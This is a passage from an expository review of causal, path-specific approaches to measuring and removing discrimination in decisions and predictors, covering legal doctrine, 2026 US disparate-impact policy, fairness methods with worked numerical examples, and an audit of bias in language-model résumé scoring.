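The benevolent rule depends on knowing which variables are proxies, and researchers use the word in different ways. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares two sentences. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association between the two. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what the model does. Tschantz breaks the various definitions down into simpler relationships, including these:

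| Element | Question about a lender and a postcode |
|---|---|
| Capacity | How well does the postcode predict race? |
| Use | Does the postcode influence the score? |
| Impact | Do scores end up associated with race? |
| Substitution | Does the model use the postcode because it cannot use race? |
| Capacity-induced use | Does the model use the postcode because it predicts race? |

A feature's capacity to act as a proxy proves little on its own, because there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag almost any feature. The last two elements concern why the model uses the postcode. The scoring formula doesn't show this, because the answer depends on how the developer or the learning algorithm would have built the model under other conditions.

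Kilbertus and colleagues' formal definition combines capacity and use. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The P before the bracket means probability, and the P inside it is the proxy. The distribution of scores must stay the same whatever value everyone's proxy is set to. This test replaces an intervention on race, which is hard to imagine, with one on a name or an address. A does not appear in the equation and matters only because Kilbertus and colleagues reserve the term "proxy" for variables that A influences.

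The example of an employer who cares about both address and commuting time shows how demanding the test is. Suppose 70 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants live in the north of a city. In the north, 80 percent of people have a short commute to the job, compared with 50 percent elsewhere. An applicant's chance of being hired is 20 percent, plus 20 points for a short commute and 10 for a northern address. The employer hires 41.2 percent of white applicants and 36.4 percent of Black applicants. Of the 4.8-point gap, 1.8 points arise through commuting time and 3 through the employer's preference for northern addresses.

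If everyone lived in the north, the employer would hire 46 percent of applicants, and if nobody did, 30 percent. The 16-point difference is proxy discrimination. If the employer stops looking at addresses and asks only how long the commute takes, the racial gap falls to 1.8 points, all of it through commuting time. Under Binkyte and colleagues' rule, this gap is legitimate if commuting time counts as an explaining variable. Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, there is still proxy discrimination, because the employer would hire 36 percent of applicants if everyone lived in the north and 30 percent if nobody did. To remove it while still rewarding short commutes, the employer would have to look at addresses again and subtract 6 points for living in the north.

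Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. A model for hiring software engineers relies heavily on years of programming experience and very little on university subject. Students who choose computer science start programming earlier, so changing a student's subject would change their experience and therefore their score. By the formal definition, the model could discriminate through university subject even though it barely uses that variable.

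Under a narrower definition, which Weerts and colleagues take from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, proxy discrimination occurs only when a proxy is predictive at least partly because of its link to the protected attribute. An insurer might use membership of a patient support group to predict health costs. If membership predicts costs because it reveals the gene for Huntington's disease, using it is proxy discrimination. An employer's software might judge applicants by their vocabulary. If education both widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the software will disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would predict their qualifications even if religion had no influence on anything. Prince and Schwarcz count this as ordinary indirect discrimination. Their definition would also clear the employer who uses addresses only to predict commuting time of proxy discrimination,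 provided race plays no part in why commuting time matters for the job.

### Legal doctrines and causal paths

The labels used in anti-discrimination law look much like the causal ones. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim link it to the direct path, because one way to prove it is to show that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared better. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, which plays roughly the role of a resolving variable. In their account, an analyst can add up the effects along the paths that business necessity does not cover and treat the total as discriminatory.

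The usual test for disparate treatment is also counterfactual. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described "but-for" causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. But the test does not determine what to hold fixed, as the disagreement between the majority and the dissenters showed.

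The doctrines do not match the paths in several cases, including those that depend on intent. A lender who refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods in order to exclude Black borrowers is guilty of disparate treatment, even though the path from race to the decision runs through the address. Another lender might draw the same boundaries because of flood risk. The two lenders could have identical equations, because a structural causal model describes what decision-makers respond to, not why they chose the rule.

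An employer can also be liable when a protected attribute had no effect on the outcome. Since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has allowed an employee to win by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. The court then still finds a violation but can grant only limited remedies.

European Union law doesn't distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in the way a causal graph distinguishes direct from indirect effects. As Weerts and colleagues explain, direct discrimination requires no intent and has very few possible justifications, whereas an organization can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct discrimination because pregnancy is inextricably linked to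 sex. In a causal graph, sex influences pregnancy and pregnancy influences the decision, so the effect of sex on the decision is indirect. An analyst who reported an indirect effect could lead a company to think that a good business reason would be enough to justify the decision.

The mismatch is more fundamental for disparate impact, which concerns a different cause. Path analysis traces how A influences the decision, whereas a court hearing a disparate impact claim asks whether the employer's practice caused the gap between groups. To answer that, an analyst would compare the gap under the actual rule with the gap under a rule without the practice. This comparison includes spurious association. In the example of religion and regional schools, ending the university's preference for one region would have closed the gap between the religious groups. Yet the preference is acceptable under both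 the skeptic and benevolent rules, because no directed path leads from religion to admission.

Business necessity is also a stricter test than labeling a variable as resolving. Even if a practice serves a real purpose, a plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the purpose and harms the group less. Treating a variable as resolving excuses any effect that passes through it, however large, even if the employer had a better alternative.

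### Disparate impact in US policy in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores generally meet this standard. A plaintiff has to prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups, and identify an alternative that would be equally effective for the employer and produce a smaller gap.

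In causal terms, the opinion makes nearly every job-related mediator a resolving variable. The company in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* lost because its diploma requirement had little to do with job performance. Under the 2026 opinion, a company might have to argue only that diplomas were useful in choosing staff. In the earlier example based on *Griggs*, the 20-point effect through the diploma is the same under either standard.

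Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that under the opinion, plaintiffs must show that the practice caused the disparity and that external factors did not. But in the diploma example, the diploma requirement and unequal schooling both caused it. The requirement would have excluded equal shares of both groups if schooling had been equal, and unequal schooling would not have affected promotions without the requirement. A causal model can show that removing either would close the gap, but not which one a court should call the cause.

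The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Employees can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, according to the housing organization NFHA (2026).

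Other federal agencies have done the same. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. It had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

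An auditor who reports only a total for "unlawful" effects would have to revise it whenever the law changes which paths count as unlawful, and might need different totals for a federal agency and a state court. Reporting the effect along each path separately avoids this, because readers can then classify the paths under whichever rules apply.

### Allowable factors in health care

Health researchers faced the same problem when they tried to measure racial disparities in treatment. In its 2002 report *Unequal Treatment*, the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to access-related factors, clinical needs, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. Later researchers, including the epidemiologist John Jackson (2021), call the factors that may justify a difference "allowable" and the rest "non-allowable".

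Suppose a patient's chance of getting a treatment is 10 percent, plus 40 percentage points if the patient is severely ill, 30 if the patient has private insurance and 3 if the patient is white. Among white patients, 50 percent are severely ill and 80 percent have private insurance. Among Black patients, those figures are 60 percent and 50 percent. Doctors then treat 57 percent of the white patients and 49 percent of the Black patients.

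| Allowable factors | Disparity |
|---|---|
| None | 8 points |
| Clinical need | 12 points |
| Clinical need and insurance | 3 points |

Adjusting for clinical need makes the disparity larger, because the Black patients are more often severely ill and should have received more treatment. The final figure is 12 or 3, depending on how insurance is treated. The 2002 definition excludes access-related factors, which suggests 3. But when McGuire and colleagues (2006) applied the Institute's definition to mental health care, they adjusted for health status and counted differences that arose through socioeconomic factors as part of the disparity. Treating insurance the same way gives 12.

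Unlike path analysis, the health-care approach does not require race to have caused the differences in illness or insurance. It classifies the reasons for a difference between groups, so a researcher who doubts that race can be a cause can still use it.

### Mediators shaped by past injustice

Black patients in this example may be sicker because they received worse care in the past, but clinical need should still be allowable. Doctors who treated them as if they were only as ill as the white patients would wrong them again. So an unjust history does not by itself disqualify a variable as a ground for decisions. Preferences are harder to classify. A patient may refuse surgery because earlier doctors behaved badly, and a hospital that records the refusal as a free choice would excuse a difference that the medical system created.

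The choice of department at Berkeley raises similar doubts, because discouragement and poor funding may both contribute to the admissions gap. Discouragement affects which department a woman chooses (the arrow from gender to department), while funding affects how many applicants that department can admit (the arrow from department to admission).

At the invented university, science admits 80 percent of its applicants and the humanities 10 percent. Because 70 percent of men but only 50 percent of women apply to science, the admission rate for men is 14 points higher than for women. If the university funded fewer places in science and more in the humanities, keeping the total the same, it could admit 60 percent of applicants in science and 40 percent in the humanities. With the same applications, the gap would be 4 points, so 10 of the original 14 points depend on how the university distributes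 places. If half of the sex difference in applications resulted from teachers discouraging girls from science, preventing that would cut the original gap to 7 points.

Labelling department as a resolving variable counts all 14 points as legitimate. That may be a fair judgement of the admissions committees, which controlled neither the funding nor the girls' schooling. It is a poor judgement of a university that gave departments less money because women preferred them, and it does not address the schools. The label depends on whose conduct is being judged, so the same path could be suspect in a complaint against the university but accepted in one against a committee. Cases like this give some support to Hu's claim that causal questions about race and sex depend on normative ones, though the dispute here is about responsibility, not the size of any effect.

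A more detailed graph can help. If records showed which girls their teachers had discouraged, an analyst could add discouragement to the graph as a mediator between sex and department. The skeptic rule would still excuse the path through discouragement, because it also passes through department. Someone who objected only to that path would have to judge each path separately.

The admissions test raises a different problem. In the earlier linear model, race affected the committee's rating through applicants' opportunities along two paths. The effect was 0.5 along the suspect path, which includes coaching, and 0.4 along the path through academic preparation.

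| Labels chosen | Objectionable effect |
|---|---|
| No variable is resolving | 0.9 |
| Preparation is resolving | 0.5 |
| Test score is resolving | 0 |
| Opportunities are a proxy | 0.9 |

Labelling preparation as resolving expresses the intended judgement. Many people would naturally label the test score as resolving instead, because a test measures ability, but this would excuse the effect of coaching as well as that of preparation. The benevolent rule cannot express the intended judgement in this graph, because every variable on the suspect path (opportunities and the test score) is also on the accepted one, so any proxy label that forbids the first path also forbids the second. Opportunities would first have to be split into coaching and schooling.

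### When the direct path is the permitted one

Affirmative action is the obvious counterexample to Binkyte and colleagues' claim that the effect along the direct path is always discriminatory and can never be justified. Its supporters accept that a university or employer may respond directly to race or sex to offset disadvantages that arise along other paths. Outside affirmative action, Title VII lets employers choose by sex or religion, though never by race, when that attribute is a genuine qualification for the job.

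Suppose the university that admitted 55 percent of each sex had deliberately taken 14 points from men to compensate for women's fewer applications to science. If department is resolving, then under the skeptic rule this is a 14-point penalty against men. A supporter of the policy sees it as a remedy, and demographic parity holds. The supporter permits the arrow from sex to admission only when it favours women. None of the rules can express this view, because a label on a path applies whichever sex the path favours.

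The law on such remedies varies by place and has changed over time. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that preferred women over equally qualified men for certain posts, as long as the employer considered each man's application individually. The US Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions in 2023. In June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans in the workplace, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

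Policies that avoid the direct path are now in dispute as well. In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Students enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardized tests, but those from more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. A group of parents says that the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at their children's expense. The district calls the policy a "colorblind lottery".

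The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted than of applicants. This observational comparison can miss an effect along one path. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are Asian American. With a single cut-off, the schools would admit 40 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. With the higher cut-off for affluent schools, they would admit 30 percent and about 24 percent. The policy would admit a quarter fewer Asian American students, yet they would still make up about 35 percent of those admitted, compared with 30 percent of applicants.

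Estimating that loss would answer the parents' complaint that the courts used the wrong comparison, but it would not show that the district discriminated. A district that wanted to reward students who did well in poor schools could have chosen the same cut-offs as one that wanted fewer Asian American students. The first district would be using a school's affluence to interpret test scores fairly, while the second would be using it as a proxy for race. The equations and the effects are the same in both cases, so evidence of intent has to come from the district's records of how it chose the policy. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect how courts treat disparate impact in employment.

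## Building predictors that use only permitted channels

An employer or court that has decided which channels are acceptable may want an automated prediction that uses only those. The simplest approach, deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, still lets it influence the prediction indirectly through unacceptable channels. Deleting everything that the attribute influences removes the acceptable channels too.

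Suppose an employer uses past records to train a model that predicts the rating Y a supervisor will give a new employee. The inputs are sex A (1 for men), uninterrupted work experience M and a skills test T. Half of the employees are men, and these equations produced the records:

- M = 2A + U_M
- T = A + 0.5M + U_T
- Y = 3A + M + 2T + U_Y

The background factors are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Men's ratings average 9 points higher than women's. Supervisors add 3 of these points because someone is a man. Another 4 come through experience. Women take more career breaks to raise children, so they have less experience, which lowers their ratings both directly and through the test. The last 2 arise because more men have technical training, which improves their test scores. The employer accepts only the training path, so 7 of the 9 points are objectionable.

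If the developer deletes A and fits the best linear formula to the other inputs, the result is 1.5M + 2.33T. Both weights are higher than in the true equation because experience and test scores partly indicate who is a man, so the weights include some of the supervisors' bonus for men. The predictions still favour men by 7.7 points. If the developer also deletes every input that A influences, none remain and everyone gets the same prediction. This removes the gap but also discards the test's information about differences in skill among women and among men.

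### Cancelling a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a way to keep a feature X while removing the influence of a proxy P on it. In their linear example, X = aA + bP + noise, and the predictor is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set P to a value p by intervention.
2. Substitute the equation for X into the predictor, which gives R = (λ₁ + λ₂b)p + λ₂(aA + noise).
3. Require the distribution of R to be the same for every p. This holds if λ₁ = −λ₂b.
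4. Choose the remaining weight, λ₂, to fit the training data.

The predictor is then λ₂(X − bP), which uses P only to cancel P's influence on X. If P influences none of the other inputs, leaving P out is enough.

In the employer's case, experience is the proxy and the test is the feature, so the predictor may use T − 0.5M. The coefficient must be the causal effect of experience on test scores. A regression of test scores on experience alone gives 0.75, because sex influences both, and subtracting 0.75M would penalize experience. The general procedure also requires a class of predictors flexible enough to cancel the proxy's effect. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the procedure works under these assumptions but ran no experiments.

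They also tried to remove every influence of A except what passes through a resolving variable E. If X = aA + bE + noise and the predictor cannot use A, it has to ignore X, which also cuts the permitted path from A through E and X. If it can use A, it can subtract aA from X and keep the rest, so deleting the protected attribute can make its influence harder to remove.

### Limiting the forbidden effect during training

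Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, turned the problem into constrained optimization. The developer estimates the effect along the forbidden paths and chooses the model that best fits the data while keeping this effect within set limits:

maximize the likelihood of the data, subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated forbidden effect ≤ ε₂

The fitted model describes a "fair world" as close as possible to the real one, but new applicants come from the real world, and their records carry the forbidden influence. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls predicting their outcomes with the fitted model a key difficulty. Nabi and Shpitser respond by averaging over the variables whose equations the constraint may have changed, instead of using an applicant's own values. In the employer's case, averaging over experience and test scores would leave one prediction for all men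 and one for all women.

The method requires that the forbidden effect be identifiable from the data and that the models used to estimate it be correct. Some estimators of the direct effect do not rely on the model for Y, so developers can tune that model for accuracy. When the forbidden effect is not identifiable, Nabi and Shpitser recommend collecting better data, limiting a larger effect that includes the forbidden one, or using bounds. They reject an earlier proposal to delete paths from the graph until the effect can be computed, calling this "redefining success".

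They tested the method on Florida records of Black and white defendants scored by COMPAS. They treated prior convictions as an acceptable ground for predicting reoffending and the direct effect of race as forbidden. Without a constraint, the direct effect had an odds ratio of 1.3, where 1 means no effect. Keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while deleting race lowered accuracy to 64.0 percent.

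Nabi and Shpitser also approximated COMPAS with a model that did not use race, and reported a direct odds ratio of 2.1. A formula based only on prior convictions, age and sex gives the same answer for two people who differ only in race. Their calculation fixed the average prediction for people with the same record but let it differ by race, so the 2.1 does not show that the formula itself still had a direct effect after race was deleted.

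*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps this approach but states the goal as minimizing risk, the predictor's expected loss, while constraining the effect along any chosen set of unfair paths.

### Correcting the mediators

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, objected that both earlier methods discard useful information. Cancelling a proxy can remove everything the proxy says about a person, and averaging over mediators removes even more. Their alternative replaces each affected mediator with the value it would have had without the forbidden influence:

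1. Fit the equations of the causal model.
2. Use them to work out each person's background factors from their record.
3. Recompute the mediators with A at its baseline value along the forbidden arrows and its real value along the others.
4. Make the prediction from the corrected mediators, with A at baseline along the direct arrow if that is forbidden too.

With women as the baseline, a man with M = 3 and T = 4 has background factors U_M = 3 − 2 = 1 and U_T = 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. Without the forbidden influence, his experience would be 1 and his test score would be 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3, which still includes the 1 point from technical training. His predicted rating is then 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The original equation gives 14, and the 7-point difference equals the objectionable effect.

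| Predictor | Formula, apart from a constant | Average advantage for men | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3A + M + 2T | 9 | 1 |
| A deleted | 1.5M + 2.33T | 7.7 | 2 |
| Everything A influences deleted | None | 0 | 29.3 |
| Proxy cancelled | 3.4(T − 0.5M) | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Mediators corrected | M + 2T − 4A | 2 | 13.3 |

The corrected predictor keeps exactly the accepted 2 points and removes the 7 objectionable ones. Removing them accounts for 12.3 of its total error of 13.3. The error measures distance from past ratings, so a predictor that copied the supervisors' bias would look more accurate.

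Correction also has a drawback, because a woman with the same experience and test score as the man above would get a prediction of 11, which is 4 points higher than his. A rule against any explicit use of sex would forbid this, even though the correction is meant to cancel other effects of sex.

The method also depends on getting the equations right. If the equation for experience omits a way in which sex influences it, that influence ends up in the estimated background factor and remains in the "corrected" value. Chiappa and Gillam dealt with this by training a neural network with hidden variables in place of the background factors, and penalizing it when the hidden variables' distributions differed between the sexes.

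They first tested the correction method on Berkeley data that they had altered to favour men directly. Predictions from sex and department were 71.6 percent accurate, and predictions from department alone were 67.9 percent accurate. The correction method removed the direct effect of sex with little further loss of accuracy, reaching 67.1 percent.

On the Adult census records, they forbade the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82.9 to 80.2 percent after 8,000 training steps and, after 20,000, to 74 percent, which they describe as no better than a dummy classifier. They report 72 percent for Nabi and Shpitser's method. The results favour correcting the mediators, but only if the developer stops training at the right time.

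### How much a permitted path should carry

The methods of 2017 and 2018 restrict the forbidden paths. In the employer's case, cancelling the proxy leaves men 3.4 points ahead in the predictions, but the permitted path puts them only 2 points ahead in real ratings. Men also get higher ratings for reasons the predictor can no longer use directly, so training raised the weight on the test score, and some of the forbidden advantage returned through the permitted path.

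Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a rule that excludes this. If a path is forbidden, the effect of A on the prediction along it must be zero. If it is permitted, perhaps because of business necessity, then

effect of A on the prediction along the path = effect of A on the real outcome along the path

Removing all influence through the accepted path would leave a real difference in skill out of the prediction, while allowing 3.4 points of influence would overstate that difference.

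The rule also connects two criteria that usually conflict. If no path is permitted, it leads to demographic parity. If every path is permitted, it leads towards predictive parity, under which people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. Permitting only some paths gives a criterion between the two.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the rule to COMPAS. They imagined a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but forbids both the direct effect of race and its effect through the offence record and the charge. The figures below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a higher risk for non-white defendants.

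| Part of the gap | Real reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden effects. It passes on the spurious part, which is statistically indistinguishable from the one in real reoffending. If the court had instead accepted the offence record as a permitted channel, it could still have asked why the effect along that path was 7.7 points for COMPAS and 5.1 for reoffending, although the 95 percent intervals just overlap.

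The comparison depends on how accurately the outcome is measured. If police are more likely to catch non-white people who reoffend, recorded reoffending exaggerates the effect of race, and so will a prediction that matches the records.

### What each path costs in accuracy

Removing a path usually makes predictions fit past outcomes less well. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure this for each removal with the path-specific excess loss, which is the expected loss of the best predictor after an effect is removed minus that of the best predictor before.

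Take a simpler case with one mediator, M = 2A + U_M and Y = 2A + M + U_Y, with half of the people in each group and background factors as before. The best linear predictors are:

| Effects removed | Formula, apart from a constant | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2A + M | 4 | 1 |
| Direct | M | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect | 2A | 2 | 3 |
| Both | None | 0 | 6 |

Removing both effects adds 5 units of error, but the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the direct effect adds 1 unit if done first and 3 if done second. Removing the indirect effect adds 2 units if done first and 4 if done second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over the possible orders, which gives 2 units for the direct effect and 3 for the indirect one. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a total among its contributors. Each removal narrows the gap by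 2 points, which is 1 point per unit of added error for the direct effect and 0.67 for the indirect one.

One way to build such predictors from real data is to train a neural network to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the squared distance between each effect of the protected attribute on the prediction and that effect's target. The target is zero for an effect that is to be removed, and for any other it is the corresponding effect on the real outcome. A search then looks for the smallest λ at which tests on held-out data no longer detect a violation. If the held-out sample is small, these tests can miss real violations, and the search would then choose a λ that is too small.

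In 2018 US census data on salaries, removing the indirect effect of sex reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men and women the most per unit of accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from this and two other data sets that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. But accuracy in the census data is measured against actual salaries. If employers underpaid women, a model that predicts those salaries less accurately may be closer to what the women should have earned.

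### Thresholds that enlarge small effects

A prediction can satisfy all of these requirements and still lead to decisions that do not. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 51 percent of male applicants and 49 percent of female applicants. The company trains a model to predict the chance of being hired from sex alone, then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50 percent. It now hires every man and no women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

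The same can happen along an indirect path. Suppose the invented university replaced its committees with a score based on its admission rates (80 percent in science, 10 percent in the humanities) and a 50 percent threshold. It would admit everyone who applied to science and nobody else, which means 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The gap would rise from 14 to 20 points, all of it through the choice of department. A threshold can also shrink a gap. With a threshold of 5 percent, the university would admit everyone and the gap would disappear.

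Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement as a person's thresholded result minus their score. An applicant who scores 0.8 and is admitted, which counts as 1, has a margin complement of 0.2. The gap in decisions between groups is the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements, and each of these splits into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Under their assumptions, these parts are the same for the best possible score as for the real outcome, so any further difference comes from the threshold.

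They therefore distinguish two kinds of permission. Under weak business necessity, the score may carry the real effect along a path, but the threshold may not add to it. Under strong business necessity, the threshold may add any amount. At the invented university, weak permission for the path through department would allow the 14 points but not the 6 added by the threshold. If a court only declares a path acceptable, it is unclear which kind of permission it means.

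### When a fair policy leaves everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They proved that when a college must follow a causal fairness rule, there is almost always another policy that everyone who values both achievement and diversity would prefer.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants. Of the 120 from group a₀, 80 are strong and 40 are weak. Of the 80 from group a₁, 30 are strong and 50 are weak. Strong students have an 80 percent chance of graduating, and weak ones 40 percent.

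| Policy | Admitted from a₀ | Admitted from a₁ | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 60 | 40 | 62 |
| Chosen by group and strength | 55, all strong | 45, of whom 30 strong | 74 |

The second policy produces more graduates than the lottery and admits more students from the smaller group. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and it is strong when every stakeholder strictly prefers the alternative policy.

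For path-specific fairness, which requires the average decision among similar applicants to stay the same when race changes along the suspect paths, the theorem has these conditions:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. They may disagree about how much diversity matters.
- The value of applicants varies continuously, without clusters at exactly the same value, and each group includes some applicants worth admitting.
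- The fairness rule sorts applicants into a finite number of kinds, and at least two of these kinds can include members of every group.

Then, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies the rule is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions can exist but are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

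In the proof, a policy that is not dominated must admit everyone above their group's cut-off. The limit on places and the fairness rule together impose more conditions than there are cut-offs, so such a policy can meet them all only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would make it fail at least one.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants and the admissions graph described earlier. A third of the applicants belonged to a group whose educational opportunities were one standard deviation lower on average. Preparation also affected the chance of graduating. The college could admit half of the applicants. For each causal fairness rule they tried, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the best policy that satisfied the rule.

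Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness for the path through test scores did especially badly. Each rule required the college to admit every applicant with a probability of 50 percent, regardless of race or test score.

A second theorem explains this result. Suppose the rule has to hold separately for every possible record, here a race and a test score. Take the record with the highest chance of admission. If the race of applicants with this record changed along the suspect path, their scores would spread over all possible values, but their average chance of admission would have to stay the same. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. Repeating the argument from the other group shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

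This argument requires that a change of race could turn any score into any other. If the change always shifted scores by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting cut-offs that differed by that number. Nilforoshan and colleagues think uniform shifts are unlikely in practice. If the records also included something that race does not influence, such as age, the college could base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

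### Replies to the objection

The theorem assumes that stakeholders care only about which applicants get in. It does not cover people who care how the decision is made, such as someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a college to reward paid coaching. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to judge policies by their consequences and would include diversity among the goals instead of adding a fairness rule. They concede that the college would then have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people value.

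This reply shows that a defender of causal rules need not accept the theorem's standard, but it doesn't make the lottery attractive. A defender would still have to explain to students from the disadvantaged group why a rule meant to protect them should leave them with fewer places.

The preferred alternatives generally set a different cut-off for each race, and the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against affirmative action rules out that kind of policy in college admissions. They are therefore a weak reason to reject a policy that colleges may lawfully adopt.

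The lottery result applies only to rules that must hold for every record. It does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's rule, which limits an average effect, although Nilforoshan and colleagues say that such rules usually still lead to dominated policies. Their proof also concerns rules that must hold exactly. If a rule tolerates a small effect, as Nabi and Shpitser's does, a policy can satisfy it without any coincidence, so the counting argument no longer shows that nearly every such policy is dominated. The problem is not limited to causal rules, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

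Finally, the theorem is about choosing a policy, which Plečko and Bareinboim separate from detecting bias in existing decisions and from building fair predictions. If an auditor finds that coaching accounts for part of a racial gap in admissions, that finding describes how the college currently decides, and the theorem doesn't make it less accurate. The college could respond by paying for coaching or changing the test, without requiring its admissions rule to cancel the effect.

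## What path-by-path tests of language models have found

Employers have begun to screen résumés with large language models, which are trained to predict text. An auditor can't read a model's scoring equation directly, but can give the model thousands of résumés and analyse the scores like any other decisions. Most audits change only the name on a résumé. These audits leave out gaps that arise because groups differ in education or experience, so they cannot show how much of the total gap comes through each channel.

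### Résumés built from population statistics

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic résumés for this purpose. For each of five occupations (nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers), they sampled real workers aged 18 to 44 from a US Census survey that records sex, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from a second survey. They drew first names from birth records for the person's sex and age, and surnames from census counts by race, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

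Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored the résumés as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored them as images, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Each gave every applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100.

Yu and colleagues split the total effect of sex or race on the score into three parts:

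Total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The test treats education and experience as qualifications covered by business necessity, and name and address as proxies. The split between qualifications and proxies depends on which changes first, so the test averages over both orders.

Five occupations, three résumé formats, two attributes and four models per format give 120 cases, 80 of them without a photo. An effect counts as present if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. The patterns overlap, and some cases fit none of them.

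| Pattern | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Larger direct effect with a photo than without | 8 of 20 pairs |

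The largest change from adding a photo was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers. Being a man raised the score by a total of 0.07 points without photos and 7.2 points with them.

### A direct effect of an attribute the model never saw

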